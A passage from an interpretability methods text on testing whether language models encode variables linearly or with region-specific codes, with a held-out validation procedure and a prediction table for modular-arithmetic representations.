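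Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using a task of completing sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. With a flexible non-linear mapping, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The mapping failed, however, when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that it works on new inputs.

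Giving each region its own linear reading makes the overall mapping non-linear, which gives it more freedom to fit the data. With two regions the extra freedom is small, but with 165 regions, one for each number, the mapping would be a lookup table that fits any code. A regional account therefore has to fit the data better than a global one by more than its extra freedom explains, and on inputs that were not used to choose the regions.

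Linear mappings can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them can make an unrelated feature imitate the variable being tested, so that the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Still, the restriction to linear mappings has worked well so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. A direction that reverses its meaning between regions would be such a case, so claiming to have found one would require strong evidence.

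### When the regions are unknown

The classes in a language model aren't known from a theorem, so a researcher has to find them first, for example with a mixture model. This search can create the differences it is meant to reveal. Suppose a probe for truth performs at chance in each of 1,000 regions, and someone tests it on 20 statements per region. In about 21 regions it will get five or fewer right by luck alone, and its direction will seem to have reversed there. On 20 new statements per region, it will average ten right answers in those same 21 regions.

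A sound procedure therefore separates finding the regions from testing them:

1. Choose a property that one can label independently, such as the truth of a statement or the size of a number.
2. Divide the texts into three sets by source or topic. Sentences from one document resemble each other too much to count as new data.
3. Find the regions on the first set, without using the labels, and then leave the borders and the number of regions unchanged.
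4. On the second set, train a decoder for the property in each region, and one decoder for all regions together.
5. On the third set, test every decoder in every region. Then swap the property between texts from different regions and check the model's answers.

If regions have separate codes, a decoder trained on one region should work on new texts from that region and fail on texts from others. The main comparison is with a single decoder trained on all regions. If it does nearly as well as the regional decoders, there is little reason to think that the regions have their own codes.

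The comparison also needs matched groups, as with the units modulo 165. Researchers can split a large collection of texts arbitrarily into groups of the same sizes as the regions. Training a decoder on one group and testing it on another then shows how much accuracy falls just because the texts changed. Where possible, the texts should differ in only one respect. In the conversations where a truth direction flipped, for instance, both the topic and the role the model was playing had changed. Keeping one fixed while varying the other would show which matters.

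Another useful test is to plot transfer accuracy against the distance between regions. A decoder's accuracy should fall gradually with distance if the regions are pieces of one smooth curve, but drop suddenly at a border, even between neighbouring activations, if they have separate codes.

### The predictions side by side

The table lists the predictions for modulus 165, except in the fourth row, which uses the small codes for 15. In the middle column, the classes share their subspaces and reverse the waves. The last column gives the results that Chen and colleagues report in the main text of their paper, along with the closest published experiments on other tasks.

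| Test | Separate subspaces | Shared subspace, used differently | Factored code | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the waves in each class | may differ between classes | same for shared primes | same for shared primes | yes, as counts and shares of variance |
| Dimensions of J₃ pooled with a matched set of units | 15 | 8 | 8 | no, only random sets of equal size |
| Decoder modulo 11, from units to J₃ | 10% right | 20% right, with inverted remainders | 100% right | no |
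| Variance explained by one part per prime (for 15) | 63% | 81% | 100% | no |
| centre(J₁₅) − centre(J₅) against centre(J₃) − centre(J₁) | unrelated | equal | equal | no |
| Swap of the part modulo 11 between classes | remainder lost | inverse of the source's remainder | the source's remainder | no; Zheng and colleagues swapped components of small algebras |
| Change of the class signal for 3 | other remainders lost | other remainders inverted | other remainders unchanged | no |
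| Removal of J₁₅'s directions | harms J₁₅ only | harms J₁, J₃, J₅ and J₁₅ | harms J₁, J₃, J₅ and J₁₅ | no; Tao and colleagues disabled attention heads in a related task |
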